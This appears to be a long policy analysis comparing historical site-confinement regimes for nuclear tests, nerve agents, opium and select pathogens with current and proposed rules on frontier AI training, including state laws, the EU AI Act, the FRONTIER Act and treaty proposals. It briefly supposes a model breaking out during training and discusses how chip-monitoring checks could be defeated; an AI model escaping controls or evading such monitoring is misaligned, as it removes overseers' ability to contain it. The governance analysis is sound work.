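The Threshold Test Ban Treaty used location to make a different limit measurable. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side would watch the other with seismometers, which record the size of the shock and not the yield. Seismologists convert one into the other with a formula of this form:

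magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The values of a and b depend on the rock, so the treaty's protocol required each side to hold all its weapon tests within sites whose boundaries and geology it had disclosed. It also required each side to supply the yields of a few past tests so that the other could calibrate its instruments.

Estimates of an explosion's size depended heavily on calibration for the local rock. With commonly used values, a 150-kiloton explosion in the hard rock of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk registers about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the values for Nevada's softer ground would put the same explosion at more than 400 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets were cheating. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, while many seismologists attributed the high readings to geology. The two governments had not yet exchanged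 calibration data because neither had ratified the treaty.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory, and a new protocol in 1990 brought the Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force. The protocol listed Nevada as the American test site, and Semipalatinsk and the Arctic island site of Novaya Zemlya as the Soviet ones. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the shock wave at the site, using a cable in a nearby hole. Each country chose its own sites and could add one by giving a year's notice, so the rule confining tests to listed sites was much less restrictive than it sounds. A separate treaty covered explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging underground storage, and the Soviet Union carried out dozens of these far from its test sites.

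The treaty did not last long in practice, for political reasons. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Kazakhstan closed Semipalatinsk in 1991, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### One small facility for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a site rule with limits on quantity and equipment. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been weapons and have almost no other use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, which includes testing gas masks and detectors. It may never hold more than one tonne in total and, with some exceptions, must make these chemicals only at a "single small-scale facility".

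Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex keeps that facility small. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits are meant to prevent a country from using the facility to stockpile quickly for a war. The national government chooses the site and declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects it and may install monitoring instruments.

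The exceptions are graded by quantity and purpose:

| Where production takes place | Limit per year | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | 1 tonne, counting everything the country acquires | All four |
| One other approved facility | 10 kilograms | Protection |
| Further approved facilities | 10 kilograms each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals |
| Ordinary laboratories | Under 100 grams each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals |

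The ordinary laboratories do not have to declare themselves to the OPCW or accept its routine inspections, so a university chemist can make a few grams of a listed compound for a cancer study without waiting for an international inspector. Protective work does not qualify for this exemption, presumably because it is the closest to weapons research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not confine chemicals that industry needs. Commercial use seems to have mattered more than toxicity in deciding which chemicals to confine. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but manufacturers use large quantities of it to make plastics. It is in Schedule 3, so a company may produce it at any plant, subject to declaration and possible inspection.

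Fewer than 30 Schedule 1 facilities have been subject to OPCW inspection in recent years, and the known violations have happened elsewhere. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Schedule 1 can also omit newer agents. The Novichok nerve agents used in Salisbury in 2018 were not added until 2020, so the single-facility rule did not cover them before then, although the convention's general ban on chemical weapons did.

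### Licensed opium fields

Opium is the best example of confining something that has a large legitimate market, since hospitals need morphine. Under Article 23 of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961), a country that allows opium production must have a government agency designate "the areas in which, and the plots of land on which" farmers may grow poppies for opium. Each farmer needs a licence that states the size of the plot. The farmer must sell the entire crop to the agency, which takes possession within four months of the harvest. The location rule is one part of a state monopoly meant to keep opium out of the illegal trade.

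India, the main legal producer of opium, allows the crop to be grown only in tracts that its government announces each year, in three states. Officials measure the fields and weigh the opium, but some is still sold illegally. Farmers whose yield looks too low can lose their licences, because a poor harvest may mean that someone has diverted part of it.

Factories now extract most of the world's legal morphine from poppy straw, the dried heads and stems of the plant, rather than from opium. Article 23 requires designated plots only for poppies grown for opium, so it covers a minority of legal morphine production. Straw producers such as Australia do not need to designate plots under it, though they must control the crop in other ways.

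Illegal poppy growers ignored the restriction from the start. Poppy fields are easy to see, and the United Nations surveys them by satellite. It estimated that Afghan farmers grew 233,000 hectares of poppies in 2022 and only about 11,000 in 2023, after the Taliban banned the crop. Satellites had recorded the earlier crops too, but cultivation fell only when people on the ground were able and willing to stop it.

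The same convention applies the system to cannabis, but the United States restricted growing more than the convention required. For about 50 years, a single farm at the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American researchers could legally use. Researchers complained about the quality and variety of the cannabis, and in 2021 the government began to approve other growers.

### Approved laboratories for dangerous pathogens

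American law confines other dangerous pathogens to approved sites. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the agriculture department, covers organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, including anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth virus. Nobody may possess, use or transfer one without a certificate of registration. Any suitable organisation may apply, wherever it is, and a little over 200 have registered.

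The certificate names the organisation, one physical location, the particular agents and the work it may do with them, and lasts no more than three years. A university that wants to move its anthrax into a new building must therefore amend its registration, even if the staff and methods stay the same. Conduct rules apply too. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the organisation must have plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, train its staff and keep an inventory. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, inspectors of a new high-containment laboratory also ask for documents showing that every mechanical system works, and then visit the site. The Kansas laboratory has been held up at this stage. Congress had ordered a foot-and-mouth permit for the successor to Plum Island, but the Kansas laboratory still cannot work with the virus without the same certificate.

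The containment a laboratory needs depends on its biosafety level, from 1 for minimal hazards to 4 for the most dangerous. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, such as the self-closing double doors required at level 3. Some laboratories rely more on the building than others. In a level 3 laboratory for large animals, infected cattle walk around the room, so the walls are the main barrier. Even there, certifying the walls alone would be of little use, because staff could carry the virus out themselves and have to shower, scrub their fingernails and blow their noses before leaving.

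Small amounts of toxins are exempt, so a researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin without registering. This exemption does not cover live viruses or bacteria on the list, because they can multiply. However, a hospital that finds one in a patient's sample is exempt if it reports the finding and then destroys the sample or passes it to a registered laboratory within a week.

Approval has not stopped serious failures. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before any trial. At that time the law controlled transfers of such agents but not possession, and Congress tightened it in 2002. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that another Army facility, at Dugway in Utah, had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. Dugway's staff had irradiated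 the spores and believed they were dead. The suspect at Fort Detrick had authorised access and Dugway's own staff sent out the anthrax, so neither failure began with a break-in.

### How the systems compare

| What the rule confines | Who picks the site | Conduct rules there | How others check | Small-scale exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live foot-and-mouth virus in the US | Congress limited the choice; federal departments chose | Select agent rules | Registration and inspection | None by quantity |
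| Live smallpox virus | WHO and the two host governments | Highest containment; WHO review of research | WHO visits about every two years | None for live virus; up to 20 per cent of the genome |
| US and Soviet nuclear weapon tests | Each government, by listing | 150-kiloton limit; disclosure of data | Seismometers; on-site measurement above 50 kilotons | None; peaceful explosions had their own treaty |
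| Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Each government | Limits on purpose, quantity and equipment | OPCW inspections and instruments | Laboratories making under 100 grams a year |
| Poppies grown for opium | A national agency | Licence; sale of whole crop to the agency | Measuring fields and weighing crops | None; poppies for straw or seed fall outside |
| Select agents in the US | The applicant, if the government approves | Security, biosafety, staff checks, records | Inspection and renewal every three years | Small amounts of toxins; short-term diagnostic samples |

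All these systems have conduct rules at the permitted sites, so governments have used confinement to supplement conduct rules, not replace them. They have usually let someone closer to the work choose the exact site. The two smallpox repositories are the only sites in the table that an international body has authorised by name while allowing no new ones.

### What made confinement workable, and what AI shares

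Confinement has worked best for hazards that depend on a scarce physical object. Eradication removed every natural source of smallpox, so the virus remained only in freezers, and most of those holding it lost little by giving it up. Nerve agents were also easier to confine because they have few legitimate users, and one small facility can meet a country's needs. Nuclear tests were easier to monitor because seismometers could detect them from thousands of kilometres away. When a hazard cannot be detected remotely, checking depends on declarations and visits, which allowed six vials of smallpox to sit in a storeroom for about 60 years.

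AI chips have some of these features. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and a cluster big enough for a frontier pre-training run fills a large building and uses a great deal of electricity. But the chips are commercial goods sold by the million, and many of their users are not frontier developers. In this respect they are closer to phosgene than to sarin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not confine phosgene to approved sites.

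The largest training runs have few legitimate users, though those users have far more money at stake than the keepers of smallpox ever did. A large data centre is visible from space, but the same chips may be training a model or answering customers' questions. Opium officials have a similar problem, and they walk the fields because poppies grown for seed look the same from above as those grown for opium. A rule built around giant pre-training runs could also lose much of its reach, as Article 23 did, if developers came to get most of their improvement from later stages of training, spread over smaller sites.

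Model weights fit the precedents worst. They are scarce only while the developer keeps them secret, and a copy emits no detectable signature. Lawmakers made the exemptions in the table for small quantities of chemicals and toxins because a small quantity can do only limited harm, but they made none for live viruses. A compute threshold reasonably follows the same logic as the chemical exemptions, because a much smaller training run usually produces a weaker model. But a finished model is more like a virus, because a thief with one copy can make as many more as their computers can hold.

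The precedents also differ from AI in what happens to the product. Smallpox virus is supposed to stay in its repository, and a nuclear test leaves nothing worth stealing. Opium does leave the field, so the Single Convention makes the state buy the whole crop. A developer trains a model to run it for customers, usually from many data centres. A law that confined only the training would let the weights go anywhere afterwards, so it would need a second set of rules to control their movement.

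## What current and proposed rules require of training wherever it happens

Conduct rules can still apply after a model's weights leave the training site. Three American states and the European Union have imposed such rules on frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. The rules differ in who decides how much safety is enough and in how much they require before a model is ready for release.

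### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, though most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as a company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must also cover the security of unreleased weights, so it matters during training as well as afterwards.

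Each company writes its own plan, and the law requires the company to follow it. A developer that promised weekly tests during training would break the law by skipping them, but one that promised a single test at the end could lawfully run only that test.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. If a critical safety incident occurs, they have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The larger developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

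According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its thresholds match California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of each developer's compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reports.

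None of these states certifies training sites or limits where they may be. The three largest American sites are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, which have no frontier AI laws. But the developers that train there have duties under California's law because they do business in California.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if it trained the model in Texas. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. About 3,200 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in three months.

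The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that a run will pass it. It must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is the closest the Act comes to regulating a training site. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million, compared with the $1 million California can seek for one violation.

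A voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites American companies' signatures as part of the basis for a US federal law, although Meta refused to sign. Signatories must finish a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. They run lighter evaluations at set points during development, for example after a given amount of compute. Before release, they send the Commission a full report, which usually requires work by outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

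The Code also requires signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that holds a copy of unreleased weights, and to restrict physical access to those places, though the developer still chooses them. The EU's rules regulate conduct during training more than any others now in force, because notice can come before the run ends and developers must do some testing during it.

### The FRONTIER Act

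The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan that summer, uses the 10^26 threshold. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, so a developer could not stay below it by moving work into post-training. The bill sets three tiers of developer, and each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

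| Tier | Developers included | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Report on each model at release; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Published safety framework; registration; yearly audit; summaries of risk from internal use |
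| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers and could revoke a licence if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. Verifiers would have access to records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the planned fixes were enough.

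Under this schedule, a training run could begin and end between two regular reports. The largest site in May 2026 could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about 19 days. Verifiers would have to file an extra report within seven days if they found that an earlier assurance no longer held, and the government could order an assessment at any time. But the bill would not require developers to give notice of individual runs.

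The bill's strongest power applies during training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for ordinary breaches of the reporting and assessment duties. Incidents would have to be reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone's life was at risk.

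The bill would require a large developer to register before developing a frontier model and to list its main place of business and each American office, but not the data centres where it trains. An emergency order could, however, depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so the Secretary could presumably let a run continue only on isolated computers, or only at a site with better protection. Such an order would restrict one developer for a few months and would not create a general list of permitted sites.

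### Government access before release

Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would not regulate training itself. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. They would hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, which would create another copy to protect. The agency could offer advice, but developers would not need its approval or have to fix the problems it found. A developer that withheld access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance.

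Warner's bill covers models based on what they can do, or could do after modification. It has no compute threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But a capability test is hard to apply before a training run, when only the planned compute is known.

His companion bill does regulate facilities. It would require any data centre that draws 25 megawatts or more to disclose its electricity and water use, backup power and distance from its neighbours, whether or not it trained AI. The 32,000 H100s that could pass 10^26 FLOP in three months would draw about 45 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The bill would therefore cover most sites capable of such a run, although some with more efficient chips could fall below the threshold. The published data would help officials find large sites but would not show which ones were training a frontier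 model.

The Trump administration already has a voluntary version of early access. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to submit their most powerful models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to publish its evaluation method, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding it is. But not all government action has been voluntary for developers. That June, according to CNA, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

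### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in November 2026, would put federal officials inside AI companies. It has no named author or sponsor and no draft bill. The standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels and safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

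Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers and review safeguards while each model was being built. The framework compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check protections against theft and misuse. No other American proposal described here puts government staff inside the companies so directly during training. The framework does not explicitly give anyone the power to stop a training run, so its effect would depend on what a later bill let examiners do when they found a problem.

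The examiners would inspect facilities but not approve them, and would follow a developer to any new site it opened.

### Safety cases before a run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers complete a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators show the regulator why their installations were safe, instead of merely following a list of general rules.

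The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the broad claim might be that nothing catastrophic will happen before the next full review. The developer might argue that nobody can steal the checkpoints and that the model cannot reach outside networks, using the results of attacks by a hired team as evidence. It would be harder to show that the model will not be able to help someone make a biological weapon, because the model does not exist yet. The developer would have to extrapolate from smaller models and commit to pausing at set points to test whether the forecast was still accurate.

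A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that a plane with a long record of service was safe. A company eager to start training may make similar assumptions, so its safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it.

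A developer's argument that a training run is safe would have to cover the site, because safety depends partly on guards and network connections. The developer could still make that argument for any site, but would have to revise it if the run moved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic says it has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but no law required the delay.

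### Duties during training and duties at release

| Instrument | Before or during training | At or before release | Treatment of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Company's own framework; weight security; incident reports | Report on the model | None named or certified |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice; evaluations at set points; security; incident reports | Full report to the Commission | Security of physical infrastructure; internal register of where weights are |
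| FRONTIER Act | Registration; framework; verifier's assessments; emergency orders | Report on the model | Office addresses only |
| Secure AI Development Act | None | NSA access for 21 days; registration of the model | None; companion bill covers large data centres |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None |
| November 2026 framework | Safeguards by hazard level; resident examiners | Testing of defence AI before use | Examiners may enter facilities |
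| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Safety case before the run | Outside the proposal's main aim | Site would form part of the evidence |

Executive Order 14409 and Warner's access bill would apply too late to prevent a theft of weights, or a break-in by the model, during training. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover the period before release partly through rules on internal use, but such rules do not necessarily require a test at a particular point in training.

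### The case for conduct rules

Conduct rules can apply at every stage of a model's development, including post-training and evaluation at sites too small for a location rule to cover. They also still apply when a developer rents computers from a new supplier, because the duties fall on the developer.

Conduct rules are also fairly easy to revise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers standards from NIST because NIST regularly updates its guidance with help from industry. But that guidance is usually voluntary, so some of the flexibility comes from companies' freedom to ignore it. A government could also revise the standard for an approved site, so the advantage of conduct rules here is that a developer can change its methods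 or move its work without waiting for a new certificate.

The main objection is that the current rules rely on disclosure and on standards that companies write for themselves. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that the government should set binding standards and make independent audits mandatory. SB 53 is open to this criticism because a company can satisfy it by following a weak plan. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter, because the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the biggest developers would undergo outside assessment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, still describes it as mainly a visibility bill, though one with serious enforcement.

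Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would assess whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could use that test to justify considerable risk. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn’t Introduced Yet* compares a draft that uses the same standard to the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on company accounts, and warns that such assessments tend to become box-ticking unless the standard has a firm minimum. The developer would also hire its own verifier, although the licence would impose rules on conflicts of interest.

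Conduct rules also depend on some tests that do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the central requirements of one federal proposal, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that nobody had yet developed. This is a serious problem for conduct rules, but certifying facilities would solve only part of it. Inspectors can already check a data centre's locks and network connections, but inspecting the building cannot establish what an unfinished model will be able to do.

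Disclosure duties can also fail because companies do not report incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU duty may be part of the reason. Clearer definitions would help, but a regulator would still depend on the company to recognise and disclose an incident.

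A legislature can answer much of this objection without confining training. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises recommendations that California published in November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards itself, independent testers would check companies at every stage, including training, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Together with the hazard levels and resident examiners in the federal framework, these measures would replace companies' own standards with public ones and self-reporting with inspection.

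Examiners need to know where to go. A developer may rent computers in several states, and the FRONTIER Act's register of offices would do little to help examiners find them. Adding the address of every major training site to the registration form would be a modest change that leaves the developer free to choose its sites, though it would not reveal a developer that never registered. If each run had to wait for an examiner to approve the building, the scheme would become an approved-site rule.

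### Congress after the November elections

The elections made binding federal rules more likely but did not give supporters of such rules enough votes to override a veto. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

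President Trump has given little indication that he would sign a strong bill. In September, he said that existing law gave the government adequate tools, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senators from both parties were then discussing whether to require developers to take reasonable precautions, which government auditors could check. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled.

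The pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes another House proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency, and leave states free to impose stricter rules.

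Senator Maria Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her October plan would have NIST write standards and require independent audits before release, along with continuous testing by government and outside experts. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats are still debating whether a new committee should handle AI.

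Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects narrower measures to have a better chance of becoming law, particularly if Congress attaches them to spending or defence bills that a president would find hard to veto. He thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" might attract enough support in both parties to override a veto. He also suggests Congress could require companies to fix their defences against Chinese theft of model weights before they train more powerful models. Developers could meet that requirement at any site.

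## Proposals to confine frontier training to designated facilities

Suppose a developer plans to pre-train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as xAI used for Grok 4. It splits the work equally between a campus it owns in Texas and one it rents in Ohio, each with 120,000 H100-equivalents. Pre-training takes about 60 days if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. The developer then copies the weights to a smaller rented campus in Virginia, where it uses 20,000 H100-equivalents for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning over 72 days.

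Conduct rules let the developer choose its campuses. Several proposals made since 2023 would take that choice away, and the strictest would forbid this run at all three campuses. American officials and members of Congress have also drafted rules about AI data centres, but these would restrict where developers train much less.

### A single facility for the world

The strictest proposal comes from an April 2023 Financial Times essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, reprinted in Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth imagined a highly secure, air-gapped site called the Island, where experts could try to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent system that learns and acts without supervision. All other attempts to build one would be illegal. The Island's developers could sell a system to the outside world only once it was provably safe.

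Hogarth modelled the Island on the strict controls on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Companies could still build narrower AI systems elsewhere, under rules like those for new medicines. He called the Island a thought experiment and did not say where it would be or who would choose the site.

He also set no compute threshold, which would make the ban very hard to enforce. The developer in Texas could say that it was only building a better chatbot, and nobody could prove otherwise before the training run. His main precedent, the European particle physics laboratory CERN, gives the proposal little support because no law stops anyone else from building a collider as large. CERN has the largest one because such machines are enormously expensive. The two smallpox repositories are a closer precedent.

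Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) supplied many of the missing details. It proposes a treaty that would make MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced AI models above a compute threshold, with a suggested value of 10^24 FLOP. In one version, national regulators would audit and monitor runs above a lower threshold, and runs above a higher one would be illegal outside MAGIC. About 320 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in three months, so the ban would affect far more organisations than today's leading developers. The run in the example uses 500 times the suggested threshold, and its reinforcement learning alone uses 50 times the threshold.

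MAGIC would have one facility, in a politically neutral place such as Singapore. Its computers would have no internet connection. Its scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and they would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They would start with models at the level of GPT-4, try to build safer versions, and move on to more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe. Member countries would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, from the ban.

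Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a single facility because a model may become dangerous during training, so testing only the finished model would be too late. Overseers therefore need to monitor the run constantly and be able to stop it. That is a good reason for oversight during training, but it does not require a monopoly, because inspectors with the power to stop a run could work at several sites. The better argument for a monopoly is that it removes competition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be slower and less capable at first, which a company with rivals would find hard to accept.

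They acknowledge several weaknesses. Concentrating research in one place could slow it down because different groups try different ideas, so they would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Another variant would let outside researchers use a central bank of computing power remotely, though it would presumably have to be separate from the air-gapped computers.

Member countries would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies to block large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. In the example, the order would cover the rented campuses in Ohio and Virginia, but it would cover the Texas campus only if it also applied to companies using their own chips. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues propose a directory of advanced chips and export controls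 on countries that stay outside the treaty or break it.

They also expect the threshold to fall as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. They do not assess whether governments would agree to any of this, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans.

### An allied project at secure sites

Belfield would also bring frontier runs together, but under a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would carry out these runs at facilities with extensive security controls, and would presumably choose the sites. He argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single state.

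Belfield's case depends heavily on cost. In 2024 he thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about five gigawatts of power, and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest site in May 2026 would take about 21 years to complete such a run. If frontier runs become that expensive, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford them, and training will concentrate in a few places anyway. The partnership would then mainly determine who controls those places.

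Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers became good at distributed training. The example is already somewhat less compelling for this reason, because its developer does not need a single giant site.

The partnership would become a location rule only if governments stopped anyone else from doing frontier training. Belfield's plan starts with a pilot project and adds the remaining projects later, before seeking agreements with adversaries. He would put pressure on companies and countries mainly through access to chips. Governments could refuse to let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips unless it accepted oversight, and could stop exporting them to countries without a certified system of regulation. These controls could prevent a company from training at the frontier even if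 it had broken no law on where training may take place.

The partnership has no fixed threshold. Belfield defines frontier models as those that are larger than any yet trained and may threaten national security, and in 2024 gave the figure as 10^26 FLOP. Smaller models would stay outside the partnership. The run in the example might no longer count under this definition, because Grok 4 was about as large. A statute would need either a fixed number or an official who updates the threshold.

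### A ban on large runs, with the chips under watch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has proposed a treaty that would stop frontier training altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They think that AI much more capable than people at every mental task could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The ban would last until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades.

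The draft would let anyone train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the authorities would have to approve and monitor the run, and the developer could use only approved methods. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal everywhere. That limit is well below the current frontier. Of two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

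A separate rule would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and medium-sized companies as well as AI developers. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. However, they could perform 10^22 in 18 days, so someone with a small private cluster could train a model that required approval without getting approval. The limit on cluster size would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the approval process.

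Scher and colleagues would enforce the chip rule in three steps:

- **Finding existing chips.** Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.
- **Tracking new chips.** Governments would follow them from the few factories that can make them, to prevent smuggling.
- **Checking their use.** Inspectors would work out whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. They would have continuing physical access at first, and might later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips.

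Private owners would keep their chips but would have to move any larger cluster into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors cannot check a chip without knowing where it is. Remote checks are still at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. A voluntary scheme would not solve this, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The two countries would initially form the council that governs the agreement, and each could also make its own checks on the other.

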